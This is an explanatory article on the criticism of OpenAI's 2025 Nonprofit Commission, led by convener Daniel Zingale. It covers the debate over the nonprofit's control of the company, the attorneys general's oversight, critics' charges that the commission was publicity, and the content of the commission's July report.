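# Criticism of the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission and Daniel Zingale's Public Responses

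## Why OpenAI set up a nonprofit commission in April 2025

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission was a temporary advisory group that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, created in April 2025. It had four advisors and a convener, Daniel Zingale, who had worked for several California governors. OpenAI asked them how the charity that governs the company should use its money and technology for the public good. At the same time, OpenAI was trying to end the charity's control of the company, and it needed state attorneys general not to block the change. Most criticism of the commission, including the charge that it was a publicity exercise, comes from this overlap.

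### How a charity came to govern a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, chartered in Delaware and based in San Francisco. Its founders, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman, wanted someone other than Google to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. They chose a nonprofit so that no shareholder could demand a return. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) quotes the founding certificate, which dedicates the organization's property "irrevocably" to its charitable purpose and bars any private person from profiting from its income or assets. Since 2020 the stated purpose has been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

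OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because donations fell short of what it needed. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports $137 million in cash donations and cites a 2019 estimate that building AGI would take about $10 billion. The subsidiary could take investors' money but was under the control of the nonprofit's board. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. *An Open Letter* (Not for Private Gain, 2025), addressed to two attorneys general by legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, lists the other safeguards. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the nonprofit would also govern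 any AGI the company built.

Under this structure, the nonprofit had legal control of the company, including the power to appoint and remove its directors, and it also owned a stake. On paper its control was complete, but its stake was hard to value and perhaps small. The San Francisco Foundation's petition put the nonprofit's entitlement at 2 percent of profits for the foreseeable future, with Microsoft and other investors well ahead of it. The petition relied on press reports because the contracts are not fully public.

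The board's control was also limited in practice. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman soon returned to lead the company, and directors who had opposed him resigned.

### The December 2024 plan

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the business affects, and a stated public purpose. OpenAI said the new corporation would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in it, valued by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to pursue charitable projects in sectors such as health care, education and science.

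OpenAI argued that it had to restructure partly because it needed more capital than it had ever imagined, and investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares without unusual conditions. It also said that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the for-profit, and that a large block of shares would make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) noted that the post did not explicitly say the nonprofit would give up control. Opponents still read it that way, and it is hard to see how a charity could have kept much control by holding shares in a corporation that ran and controlled the business. Not for Private Gain described the legal effect. The nonprofit's directors owe the public a duty that the attorneys general can enforce. Directors of a public benefit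 corporation would owe the public no enforceable duty, and only shareholders could sue them for striking the wrong balance. The cap on investors' profits would probably also go, and AGI would by default belong to the new corporation. Some of this was guesswork. The letter described the fate of the profit cap as a rumor and the new board's independence as unknown, since OpenAI had not commented publicly on either.

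The disagreement is over whether shares can make up for the loss of control. OpenAI expected a rich charity to do more good than one that mainly provided oversight. The letter's signatories answered that the charitable purpose is for AGI to go well for everyone, and that no sum of money would serve that purpose better than control of one of the world's leading AI companies.

### What depended on finishing by the end of 2025

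On March 31, 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Japanese investment group SoftBank for up to $40 billion, valuing the company at $260 billion before the investment and $300 billion after it. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out a first payment of $10 billion in April and a second of up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion, and the whole investment to $20 billion, if OpenAI did not complete a recapitalization by the end of 2025, or in certain circumstances by early 2026.

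This recapitalization applied to OpenAI's "economic waterfall", the rules that determine who receives profits, in what order and up to what limit. SoftBank's published terms contain no condition about who appoints the board. The deadline therefore put pressure primarily on the profit caps. It also put pressure on the nonprofit's control because OpenAI had combined the two changes in one plan. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, reported the company's position that it had to remove the nonprofit's controlling role to raise funds. The two changes turned out to be separable. Later in 2025, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records that the group still made its remaining payment on December 26.

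### Why the attorneys general could object

In the United States, each state's attorney general, its chief law officer, supervises charities on the public's behalf. Two of them had jurisdiction over OpenAI: Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters and assets, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated. Under California law, a charity holds its assets in trust for its charitable purpose, and the attorney general may investigate how it uses them and go to court to protect them. Fortune described the plan as needing both officials' approval.

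Bonta and Jennings had both shown interest in OpenAI's restructuring before the commission existed. Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI on December 6, 2024, three weeks before the company published its plan, and asked how it intended to restructure, what its assets were worth and how it would transfer them. Jennings had promised in the autumn of 2024 to review any such transaction, according to MarketBeat.

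A group of California foundations and nonprofits, later named EyesOnOpenAI, pressed Bonta to go further. The advocacy group LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation, led the group. On January 29, 25 other organizations signed its first letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025). The group asked Bonta in the letter to investigate OpenAI's past conduct as well as its plans, and to seek a court order blocking the restructuring until the charitable assets had been independently valued and a governing body free of profit-seeking incentives was in place.

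The coalition cited a precedent from the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers were turning into businesses. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Under pressure from the attorney general's office and another state regulator, Blue Cross agreed to hand over more than $3 billion in shares and cash. That money went to a pair of newly created independent charities, the California Healthcare Foundation and The California Endowment. California later passed a law that requires public input, an independent valuation and the attorney general's written consent before such a conversion. That law concerns health care, so it could serve only as a model for OpenAI.

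The coalition returned on April 9 with a formal petition, which would oblige Bonta's office to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). More than fifty organizations had now signed, including several labor groups. They wanted Bonta to sue to halt the restructuring and to obtain a full accounting of the charitable assets. They wanted those assets, including the nonprofit's right to control the company, valued at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount a Musk-led investor group had recently bid. They then wanted OpenAI to be made to transfer the assets to charities wholly independent of it.

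The petition's coalition did not ask for OpenAI's own nonprofit to stay in charge because it had lost faith in the board, citing the events of November 2023 as proof that the board could not protect the nonprofit's assets. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, told KQED that the group did not oppose conversions in principle but wanted the assets "properly accounted for", with an independent entity as the result. *Not for Private Gain*, which appeared later in April, instead asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. Both groups considered the December plan unlawful, but they wanted different remedies.

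In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), dated May 15, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the coalition's petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the organization's charitable focus. The coalition met Bonta the same month, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, and sent another letter in June.

### What OpenAI asked the commission to do

OpenAI announced the commission on April 2, two days after the SoftBank agreement. The petition came a week later, so the commission cannot have been a reply to it, though the coalition's January letter was already two months old. According to OpenAI (2025), the board had directed the company to convene experts to help "OpenAI's philanthropy" understand the most urgent and intractable problems that nonprofits face. The group would gather views from people in health, science, education and public services,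 particularly in California, and submit its insights to the board within 90 days. The board would "consider" them as it reshaped the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025".

A second post, on April 15, named the members and described their work. In it, OpenAI (2025) asked them to advise the board on a public engagement process that would reach "everyday people" as well as nonprofit leaders, to collect what those people said, and to deliver findings within the same 90 days. It also asked them to consider both the risks and the promise of AI. Newsday reported in July, when the recommendations appeared, that they did not bind OpenAI.

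In both posts, OpenAI asked the commission only about philanthropy, not about who should control the company or what the nonprofit should receive if it gave up control. It assigned the commission the charitable fields in the December plan, which were health, education and science, and added public services. The commission was in effect to advise on the part of the plan that left the nonprofit with money to give away, while the attorneys general had yet to settle whether the rest could go ahead. The April 2 post fits this reading, because in it OpenAI invites readers to imagine a philanthropy that can invest more as its "affiliated company" grows in value, which describes a shareholder better than a parent in charge of a subsidiary.

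The narrow brief is understandable, because a charity that expects to own tens of billions of dollars in shares needs advice on spending the proceeds, and people who have run community foundations are better placed to give that advice than to judge a corporate reorganization. But OpenAI also presented the commission as a sign that the nonprofit would continue. Its April 15 post says twice that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", the second time in a statement by Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a board member and former head of the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had not proposed closing the nonprofit in its December plan, and the coalition and the former employees were worried about what it would still own and govern.

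### The five members

In the early 1960s, Dolores Huerta and Cesar Chavez founded the farmworkers' union that became the United Farm Workers. Monica Lozano had been publisher of the Spanish-language newspaper *La Opinión* and chief executive of College Futures Foundation, which supports college access for low-income students. Robert K. Ross, a physician, led The California Endowment, a statewide health foundation, for more than two decades. Jack Oliver, a lawyer and investment manager, had co-chaired the ONE Campaign, the anti-poverty group associated with the singer Bono.

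As convener, Zingale organized the commission's work and spoke for it in public. According to CHEAC's *Newsom Names Zingale, Others to Key Administration Posts*, he had advised the Democratic governors Gray Davis and Gavin Newsom and the Republican governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, and between those posts spent ten years as a senior vice president of The California Endowment. When OpenAI appointed him, he was also a part-time strategic adviser to Sacramento Advocates, which Capitol Weekly's *Dan Zingale looks ahead* calls a veteran lobbying firm.

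Three of the five had held positions at institutions that were challenging OpenAI. Ross and Zingale had both worked at The California Endowment, which was created as a result of the Blue Cross settlement and had signed the coalition's January letter and April petition. Lozano had chaired the Weingart Foundation, which had signed the letter.

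## The first criticism: publicity in place of an answer about control

Critics thought those connections helped explain why OpenAI had picked these five people. Within about a week of the April 15 announcement, coalition leaders, former employees, law professors and journalists had all criticized the commission, for different reasons. Some thought OpenAI was trying to win over California's nonprofits and its attorney general. Others did not object to the charitable work but complained that it had no bearing on who would control OpenAI.

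Many of these objections come from the journalist Garrison Lovely's interviews for Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*. OpenAI did not answer Lovely's requests for comment, and none of the commissioners replied immediately. Little follows from their silence, since Zingale gave the Associated Press an interview the day after OpenAI named the members.

### Timing, California and motive

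Orson Aguilar, the chief executive of LatinoProsperity and a leader of the coalition, told Lovely that the commission was "a calculated PR stunt to distract us from the real issue", which for him was that nonprofit assets were passing into private hands. His statement to the Associated Press, which Newsday carried, used the milder phrase "calculated distraction". He called the commission's members impressive in both. Before OpenAI named them, Aguilar had said the idea reminded him of 2008, when the financial institutions that helped crash the economy offered to teach everyone else financial literacy. He thought OpenAI was reacting to the coalition's campaign.

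A former OpenAI employee, whom Lovely does not name, called the plan "pandering" and said it felt like "a bribe to California, to the California nonprofit sector". The former employee thought that most nonprofits do not care about AI safety, and that the attorney general and the people he listens to presumably know little about it. A rich science and education charity would therefore please them, even if it had little to do with OpenAI's purpose.

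In Fortune, Goldman pointed to the timing. OpenAI named its advisors a week after the coalition's petition, while it still needed Bonta's approval and had a year-end deadline to meet. The petition could have prompted OpenAI to name the advisors, but not to create the commission, which predates it. Aguilar's version is more plausible because the coalition had been campaigning since January. The deadline also gave OpenAI a reason to calm its opponents. Michael Dorff, of UCLA's law school, told Lovely that the only way he could see for OpenAI to meet the deadline was "to settle with everybody", including Musk and the attorneys general.

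Nobody disputes the facts behind the charge. OpenAI mentioned California twice in its short April 2 post and set a 90-day limit that would let the board act before the end of the year. Four of the five members had made their careers in California public life. But a company based in California that expected to run a very large charity might have consulted the same people even without a regulator in mind. Jack Oliver would also be an odd choice if the critics were right, since Newsday describes him as a longtime Republican fundraiser and Bonta is a Democrat.

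A letter that the critics had not seen provides better evidence. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta on May 15, the company's lawyers complained of a "false narrative" spread by Musk and other powerful detractors. They wrote that OpenAI had created the commission to further its mission, "especially in the face of such detractors". They also gave Bonta a short biography of each member, said the commission would help the nonprofit benefit "the citizens of California and beyond", and noted that it had contacted every petitioner. No one reported on the letter until Obsolete obtained it for *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

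OpenAI used the commission in its case to the regulator, and its lawyers connected the commission with opposition to the company. This supports much of what Aguilar said. It does not show that publicity was the main purpose, because lawyers cite whatever helps their client, and OpenAI's lawyers were writing six weeks after the first announcement. The evidence also falls well short of supporting the word "bribe", since the commission could only give advice and had no grants to hand out, and the coalition continued its campaign.

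### The question the announcement left out

Todor Markov made a narrower complaint that does not depend on anyone's motives. He had left OpenAI after losing trust in its leadership, and was one of twelve former employees who asked to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against the company. He told Lovely that the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control of the for-profit, and that the commission's announcement "does not address that question in any way". OpenAI's two April posts support his claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* also notes that critics were worried about who would control OpenAI's most advanced systems, and that more charitable work would not settle that.

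The people speaking for the commission in April talked about what the charity could do. In OpenAI's announcement, board member Sue Desmond-Hellmann said the commission would ground the company's philanthropy in "real-world insight". Robert Ross hoped to use AI for "a flourishing democracy and a thriving, inclusive economy" and to make progress on problems that had long seemed intractable. Chris Lehane, who ran OpenAI's global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the effort would give nonprofits powerful AI tools and free up other donors' money by reducing charities' spending on overhead and staff. Goldman wondered whether nonprofits might end up buying OpenAI's products, but offered no evidence that OpenAI planned this.

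Zingale's first public defense, in the Associated Press interview, was similar. He wanted to put AI "in the hands of everyday people and the community organizations that serve them". He said these people should tip the scale if AI was going to bring a renaissance or a dark age. This argument is about access to the technology. Zingale did not say who should appoint the company's directors, and neither did the other three.

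In fairness, three of these four statements came with the launch and were not replies to a question about control. OpenAI got such a question a week later, when Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, asked about the Not For Private Gain letter, whose signatories wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge. A spokesperson answered that the nonprofit "will be strengthened", observed that its rivals Anthropic and xAI do not support a nonprofit, then referred to the commission and its charitable work. Of OpenAI's statements that month, this reply comes closest to the distraction Aguilar described.

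The board answered Markov's question on May 5, when OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its lawyers told Bonta that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the new corporation's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. The lawyers attributed the decision to the board's deliberation, talks with civic leaders and the involvement of both attorneys general. They also said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. But the petition they were rebutting dated from April 9, and by their own account the board did not change its December plan until May. In July, the commission took a position on control, although OpenAI had not asked it to.

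### Whether the members knew enough about AI

Lovely wrote that the advisors had "no clear experience in AI governance", meaning the rules and oversight for AI systems. OpenAI mentions none in its biographies of them. Monica Lozano had helped oversee a technology company as a member of Apple's board. Oliver's law firm, BCLP (2025), presented his appointment as a sign of the strength of its AI practice, but named two other lawyers as that practice's leaders and described Oliver as head of public policy and government affairs.

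It would be hard to find better advisers than Ross and Lozano on what community organizations need from a large funder. But OpenAI also asked the commission to weigh the risks of AI, and none of the commissioners had an evident background in them. The board that would receive the commission's advice had at least one member who did, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety. Adding a specialist like him to the commission would have met Lovely's objection but not Markov's, because OpenAI still would not have asked it about control.

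Dolores Huerta's appointment raised a different doubt. SFist's *OpenAI's Latest Hire Is 95-Year-Old Labor Activist Dolores Huerta* (2025) asked whether a company hoping to put many people out of work would really listen to someone who had spent her life defending low-wage farmworkers. Huerta had not commented publicly. Zingale told the Associated Press that she recognized the significance of AI and would be "a force in this conversation", though nobody could test that prediction in April.

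### Grants and the charitable purpose

Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA Law's center on philanthropy and nonprofits, agreed that the charity OpenAI described could do a lot of good, but she was troubled that the commission "confirms their intent to make this nonprofit a typical corporate foundation". She called this an abandonment of the original purpose, or at least "a big stretch" of it. Dorff commended OpenAI for looking for ways to use its technology for its nonprofit mission, but he did not think this should affect whether the nonprofit could abandon that mission.

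Chan Loui and Dorff were both relying on a basic rule of charity law, that a charity may not change its purpose just because the new one is worthwhile. Not For Private Gain (2025), which Dorff signed, cites a 1977 California appeal decision, *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, in which the court said that "the desirability of the new use" of charitable assets was not the issue. Chan Loui said OpenAI would have to go to court to justify a change of purpose. Dorff said it would have to show that its mission was no longer viable, and he said he had seen nothing close to a justification.

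It is less clear that making grants would change OpenAI's purpose. That purpose is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, and a charity that supplies clinics and schools with AI tools is arguably spreading those benefits. The 2015 founding certificate supports OpenAI's case even more. As San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes it, the nonprofit was to fund the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology, and giving AI tools to nonprofits is a form of distribution. But the present purpose also covers whether AGI is safe and who decides how to use it, and neither appears among the commission's charitable fields. Desmond-Hellmann described the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits as many people as possible", which makes it sound mostly about reach. Chan Loui's milder word, "stretch", seems right for the grants alone, while "abandonment" fits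 a nonprofit that makes grants and has also given up control. Giving up control was still the plan when she spoke.

Not For Private Gain quoted the line about California from the commission's announcement and saw no good reason why such plans should require the nonprofit to give up control. The nonprofit could already make grants, and had made about $10.3 million in its 2020 fiscal year and $2.6 million in 2023. Not For Private Gain also noted that the promised shares would only replace a financial interest the nonprofit already held, so OpenAI had assigned no value to control. On this reading, the commission was working out how to spend wealth that already largely belonged to the nonprofit.

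OpenAI's best answer is that shares are easier to turn into cash than rights to distant profits. Its lawyers told Bonta in May that the change would give the nonprofit "more immediate access to capital". But by then the company had agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and still expected it to hold a substantial stake, which supports the signatories' point.

### The Manhattan Project analogy

The former employee who spoke of pandering also argued that no sum could make up for the loss of control. In the employee's thought experiment, it is 1943, and a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that nuclear technology benefits humanity holds a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The example is meant to show that the nonprofit should not sell at any price, because nothing it could buy would give it as much influence over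 nuclear technology. Not For Private Gain describes a version in which the nonprofit sells to a for-profit company so that it can pursue other charitable initiatives. Dorff agreed with the former employee, saying he could see no amount of money that would let OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better.

The comparison assumes that OpenAI occupied something like the Manhattan Project's position. But in 2025 OpenAI had strong rivals, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and any of them might have reached AGI first. Control of one leading company among several is worth less than control of the only project likely to succeed. Dorff called OpenAI the market leader, which is a weaker claim than the analogy requires. The open letter's signatories also pointed out that OpenAI was not the only American organization at the frontier.

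The imaginary nonprofit also has effective control, which OpenAI's board lacked when it tried to dismiss Altman. The open letter's signatories thought weak control should be strengthened, and asked the attorneys general to make sure the board had the independence, staff and information to stand up to management.

Refusing to sell control could also have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project, whereas OpenAI depended on investors, and its lawyers told Bonta that many had declined to invest because of its structure. If the company couldn't raise enough money because the nonprofit kept control, the nonprofit could end up in charge of a laboratory that no longer mattered much, and selling would look more sensible. This was a serious argument in April, but it became much weaker once SoftBank had paid even though the nonprofit kept control.

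Finally, the analogy holds only if money cannot buy comparable influence. The signatories conceded that money could buy some influence, but said it could no longer, in practice, buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case about the Milton Hershey School Trust, which wanted to sell its controlling interest in the chocolate company Hershey Foods. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and by the signatories' account the court found that even a control premium, the extra that buyers pay for control of a company, would be inadequate. The trust existed to support a school, so controlling a chocolate company was not even its purpose. The ruling does not bind California or Delaware, but it shows that a court can treat control as something a charity should not sell at the market price.

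The analogy is most persuasive against the idea that a fair market price is enough to justify selling control. That price reflects what control is worth to other buyers, who do not share the charity's purpose. The conclusion that OpenAI's nonprofit should never sell also depends on the assumptions about rivals, working control and capital, which were debatable.

### Fair value or no sale

The former employee wanted the question of fair market value "taken off the table", which conflicted with the coalition's position. Aguilar told Lovely it was "crucial" for the attorney general to establish the market value of the charitable assets. Fred Blackwell, too, cared more about protecting the assets than about stopping the conversion.

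Lovely's reporting gave the coalition some reason to distrust a price that OpenAI's board had negotiated. At least seven of the directors whom OpenAI listed as independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. The chair, Bret Taylor, had founded Sierra, a $4.5 billion AI startup that was an OpenAI customer, though he had promised to step aside from decisions where he had a conflict.

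The coalition had included control among the assets to be valued, but it was less clear about what should happen to it. The petition called for transferring all the assets to independent charities, which could mean giving them control itself. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* calls for OpenAI to transfer the "assessed value" of the assets, which suggests money. By the former employee's analogy, accepting money for control would still have been like selling the Manhattan Project, even at a better price.

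The disagreement over whether money could compensate for losing control affects what was wrong with the commission. If it could, then who decided how to spend the money mattered a great deal, and OpenAI had started on that question before anyone had independently set the amount. If it could not, even perfect advisors on philanthropy would not have addressed the problem. The two camps also did not entirely trust each other's priorities. The former employee's remark that most nonprofits do not care about AI safety would apply to much of the coalition, perhaps unfairly, since the coalition's petition accuses OpenAI of subverting a mission "to advance safe artificial intelligence".

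The May 5 decision to keep the nonprofit in control gave the signatories of Not For Private Gain much of what they had asked for, at least formally. But in Not For Private Gain's *November Update* (2025), they concluded that the final structure put the mission ahead of profit only in decisions about safety and security. In a May statement reproduced in San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, Blackwell said that OpenAI still had not dealt with "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit", and he wanted its charitable assets moved to a public trust with no ties to any for-profit interest.

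## The July 2025 report and Zingale's defence of it

Blackwell was reacting to OpenAI's (2025) "updated plan", which changed what critics could ask for. OpenAI published the plan on May 5, a month after creating the commission, and said the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control the business. Fortune (2025) called this "reversing course", which seems fair because the December plan would have put the new corporation in charge.

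The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, now with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would own a large block of its shares. The cap on investors' profits would end. Sam Altman told employees in a letter that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI did not say how large the nonprofit's stake would be, only that independent financial advisers would support the figure.

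Nobody credited the commission with the reversal. Its members had held their posts for less than three weeks, and OpenAI said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general's offices. Altman's letter gave the commission an unclear role in what came next. He wrote that he looked forward to working out the details of the plan with the attorneys general, Microsoft and "our newly appointed nonprofit commissioners", which sounds like an invitation to discuss the restructuring. Later in the letter, he said he expected the commissioners' ideas to focus on a "more democratic AI future" and on health, education, public services and scientific discovery, which was roughly the brief OpenAI had given them in April.

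### Ekō's appeal to the commissioners

Critics who had wanted the nonprofit to keep control now had to ask what that control would consist of. The campaigning group Ekō tried to get the commission to address that question with *Tell the OpenAI Commission*, a page that gave supporters talking points and asked them to email Zingale, Dolores Huerta, Jack Oliver or Monica Lozano. The page has no date, but Ekō complains on it that Altman had removed the profit cap, which suggests that Ekō wrote it after May 5.

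Ekō mainly complained that OpenAI had not explained how the restructuring would give the board "legally enforceable powers" over the company's daily operations. It also accused OpenAI of silencing internal criticism and breaking promises. Ekō wanted the commissioners to put board oversight ahead of philanthropy in their recommendations, because it thought enforceable rules would decide whether AI served the public.

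This request raised the same objection Todor Markov had made in April. Aguilar had dismissed the commission as a distraction, whereas Ekō thought it had "leverage". The commission had no formal leverage, since OpenAI could ignore its advice. But OpenAI's lawyers had cited it in their case to Rob Bonta, and a public complaint from Huerta and her colleagues would have embarrassed the company while both attorneys general were still reviewing its plan.

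### Whether the commission was independent

Aguilar had asked in April how a commission housed within a company under commercial pressure could be truly independent. In a July Associated Press interview carried by Newsday, Zingale replied that the commission had decided early on to stay independent by having no contact with Altman. In its report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) adds that it initiated every engagement "on our terms". Both claims are the commission's own account of its conduct.

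Even if both are true, neither answers Aguilar's question. Avoiding meetings with Altman would have kept the chief executive from steering the work in person, but OpenAI had already chosen the members and, in its April announcement, set their subject and 90-day limit.

The commission also spent a good deal of time with OpenAI's most senior AI researchers. It said the company gave it "unfettered access" to them, and it praised their humility and seriousness. In their covering letter, the members told the board that this time had convinced them that OpenAI's commitment to its mission "runs deep". The members had good reason to consult the researchers, since they needed to learn about AI. But critics were worried about how executives and investors would behave when money and mission conflict, and the researchers' sincerity is little evidence of that.

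Parts of the report are also warmer toward OpenAI than one would expect from an outside reviewer. The commission quotes Altman approvingly twice and writes near the end, "We cannot improve on what OpenAI believes." But it also went beyond its brief to discuss the board's loyalties, the value of the charity's assets and even the company's products. OpenAI was considering social media and creator tools, and the commission asked it to design any such platform to limit manipulation and protect users' right to dissent. The members seem to have been free to write what they thought, though OpenAI might not have picked people likely to be more hostile.

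Who paid for the commission's work is not public. Neither OpenAI's April announcement nor the commission's report includes a budget or any information on whether members received fees. The commission had costs, since it travelled around California and had help from a principal writer, Calvin Kia Abbasi, and a community liaison, Serena Kirk. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times on the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025, the year the commission worked, but the quoted passages give no figure for the commission's costs.

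OpenAI is the most likely funder because it set up the commission. Such funding would be normal for a company's advisory panel and would not prove interference. But the commission told the nonprofit to publish plain-language accounts of its grants and investments, and the commission could have set an example by disclosing its own funding.

### Whom the commission consulted

Over three months, the commission heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations in fields such as labor, business, faith, education and health. It held seven community listening sessions, which took it beyond San Francisco's technology and charity circles to the Central Valley, the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles and the state's rural north. It also formally requested written input, and its members and staff spoke individually with colleagues and acquaintances. The commission did not list these contacts in the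 report but offered to name them on request.

The commission says the organizations "represent over 7 million Americans". This is a count of the people whom unions, churches, charities and other bodies claim to speak for. The commission itself heard from about 500 participants, or one for every 14,000 people represented. It does not explain how it reached the total or whether it allowed for overlap. It may have counted some workers twice, because the list includes both the California Labor Federation and individual union locals.

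The claim about organizations is better supported. The appendix has about 150 entries, and although several groups appear more than once, well over 100 remain. They include some of OpenAI's opponents, such as Aguilar's group (listed as "Latino Prosperity"), the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō and the advocacy group Encode AI, so the commission did not avoid its critics. Specialists also took part, including the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This partly makes up for the members' lack of expertise, which Garrison Lovely had pointed out in April.

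Other participants had ties to the commissioners. Huerta helped found both the Dolores Huerta Foundation and the United Farm Workers, and three other commissioners had worked at College Futures Foundation or The California Endowment. The Endowment also belonged to the coalition opposing the restructuring, so not all of these participants were sympathetic.

Taking part also did not mean endorsing the commission or its conclusions, since an opponent might attend a session only to repeat its objections. The commission quotes the San Francisco Foundation once, on using AI "to identify areas of need". Readers would not learn from this remark that the foundation was leading a campaign to move OpenAI's charitable assets out of the company's control.

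The commission admits that some communities were skeptical of "our process itself". It attributes this to their experience of purely symbolic consultations and of "extractive research", in which researchers take what they need from a community and give little back. It calls the skepticism "a critical form of accountability we carry forward", but does not name the communities or describe any changes it made in response.

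Participants in many fields also told the commission that consultation "too often arrives after decisions are made". OpenAI had provided a recent example by announcing its decision about control while the commission was still gathering views. The commission proposed that communities should be able to trace how their input had shaped a decision, or learn why it had not. Its report includes about twenty quotations from participants, but no account of which suggestions the commission rejected.

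### What the report says about control and money

Markov had complained that the commission's announcement ignored control. The finished report does discuss it, mainly on one of its 35 pages. The commission argued that AI is "too consequential to be governed solely by the private sector". It called the nonprofit a public asset because, by its account, OpenAI is the only major AI organization structurally accountable to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It wanted this supervision to continue after the restructuring and urged OpenAI to see it as a strength.

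The commission also wanted the nonprofit's directors to give their "highest loyalty" to its public mission, under strong conflict-of-interest rules. It wanted the for-profit arm to guarantee the nonprofit enough money to run its own programs in perpetuity, and the nonprofit to have "insulation from for-profit interference". The nonprofit would report regularly to the public, with evidence, on how well it was advancing the mission. The commission separately asked for "fair valuation of assets transferred to or governed by the nonprofit".

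The report's recommendations are closer to the coalition's position than Aguilar's remarks in April suggested they would be. The coalition had asked for a proper valuation and a governing body free of profit-seeking incentives, and five people chosen by OpenAI endorsed versions of both. That makes it unlikely that their only purpose was to distract attention from the charity's assets.

But the recommendations are much less specific than the coalition's, which had set a minimum value for the assets and said where they should go. The commission did not specify a stake, a sum, or who should carry out the valuation. It also did not say how many directors should be free of financial ties to OpenAI's business partners, or whether the nonprofit and the company should have different boards. A board could therefore accept the principle of "highest loyalty" without replacing any directors.

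The report's treatment of control has the same problem. Newsday reasonably summarised the commission's message as being that a nonprofit should continue to control OpenAI, but the report lists none of the powers that would give the nonprofit control, such as appointing and removing the company's directors or blocking a sale. Ekō had asked for enforceable powers, whereas the commission offered principles of oversight, which it said "may include" the ones described earlier, and recommended making structural changes in phases.

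This restraint is defensible because OpenAI had asked for advice on philanthropy, the members were not specialists in corporate law, and the attorneys general were already negotiating the details. Naming a price without access to OpenAI's contracts would have been guesswork. But the members didn't need the contracts to decide whether the nonprofit should have its own board, and OpenAI could easily accept general support for independence. OpenAI had also promised ten weeks earlier that the nonprofit would keep control, so backing the principle in July carried less risk than it would have in April.

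The commission does not discuss the fact that a nonprofit with guaranteed funding from one company would have an interest in that company doing well. The nonprofit would need money to employ staff who could stand up to management, and a guarantee would prevent the company from cutting off funds after a disagreement. But Blackwell wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to have no ties to any for-profit interest, and the commission's arrangement would have kept a financial tie.

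### Safety and the use of grants

Safety comes seventh among the commission's ten "strategic priorities". The commission writes that AI poses "profound risks to individuals, institutions, and democracy itself", and that the nonprofit should resist commercial pressure to respond too weakly to harm. It wants the nonprofit to fund independent safety research and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws. Labor and human rights groups would help with the testing.

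These proposals are useful and go further than the charitable fields in OpenAI's April brief had suggested. But none of the ten formal recommendations at the end of the report is devoted to safety. The fourth is that the nonprofit invest in line with the strategic priorities, and its examples include local organizing, worker power and public literacy, but not safety. The covering letter does call for an "unwavering commitment" to safety.

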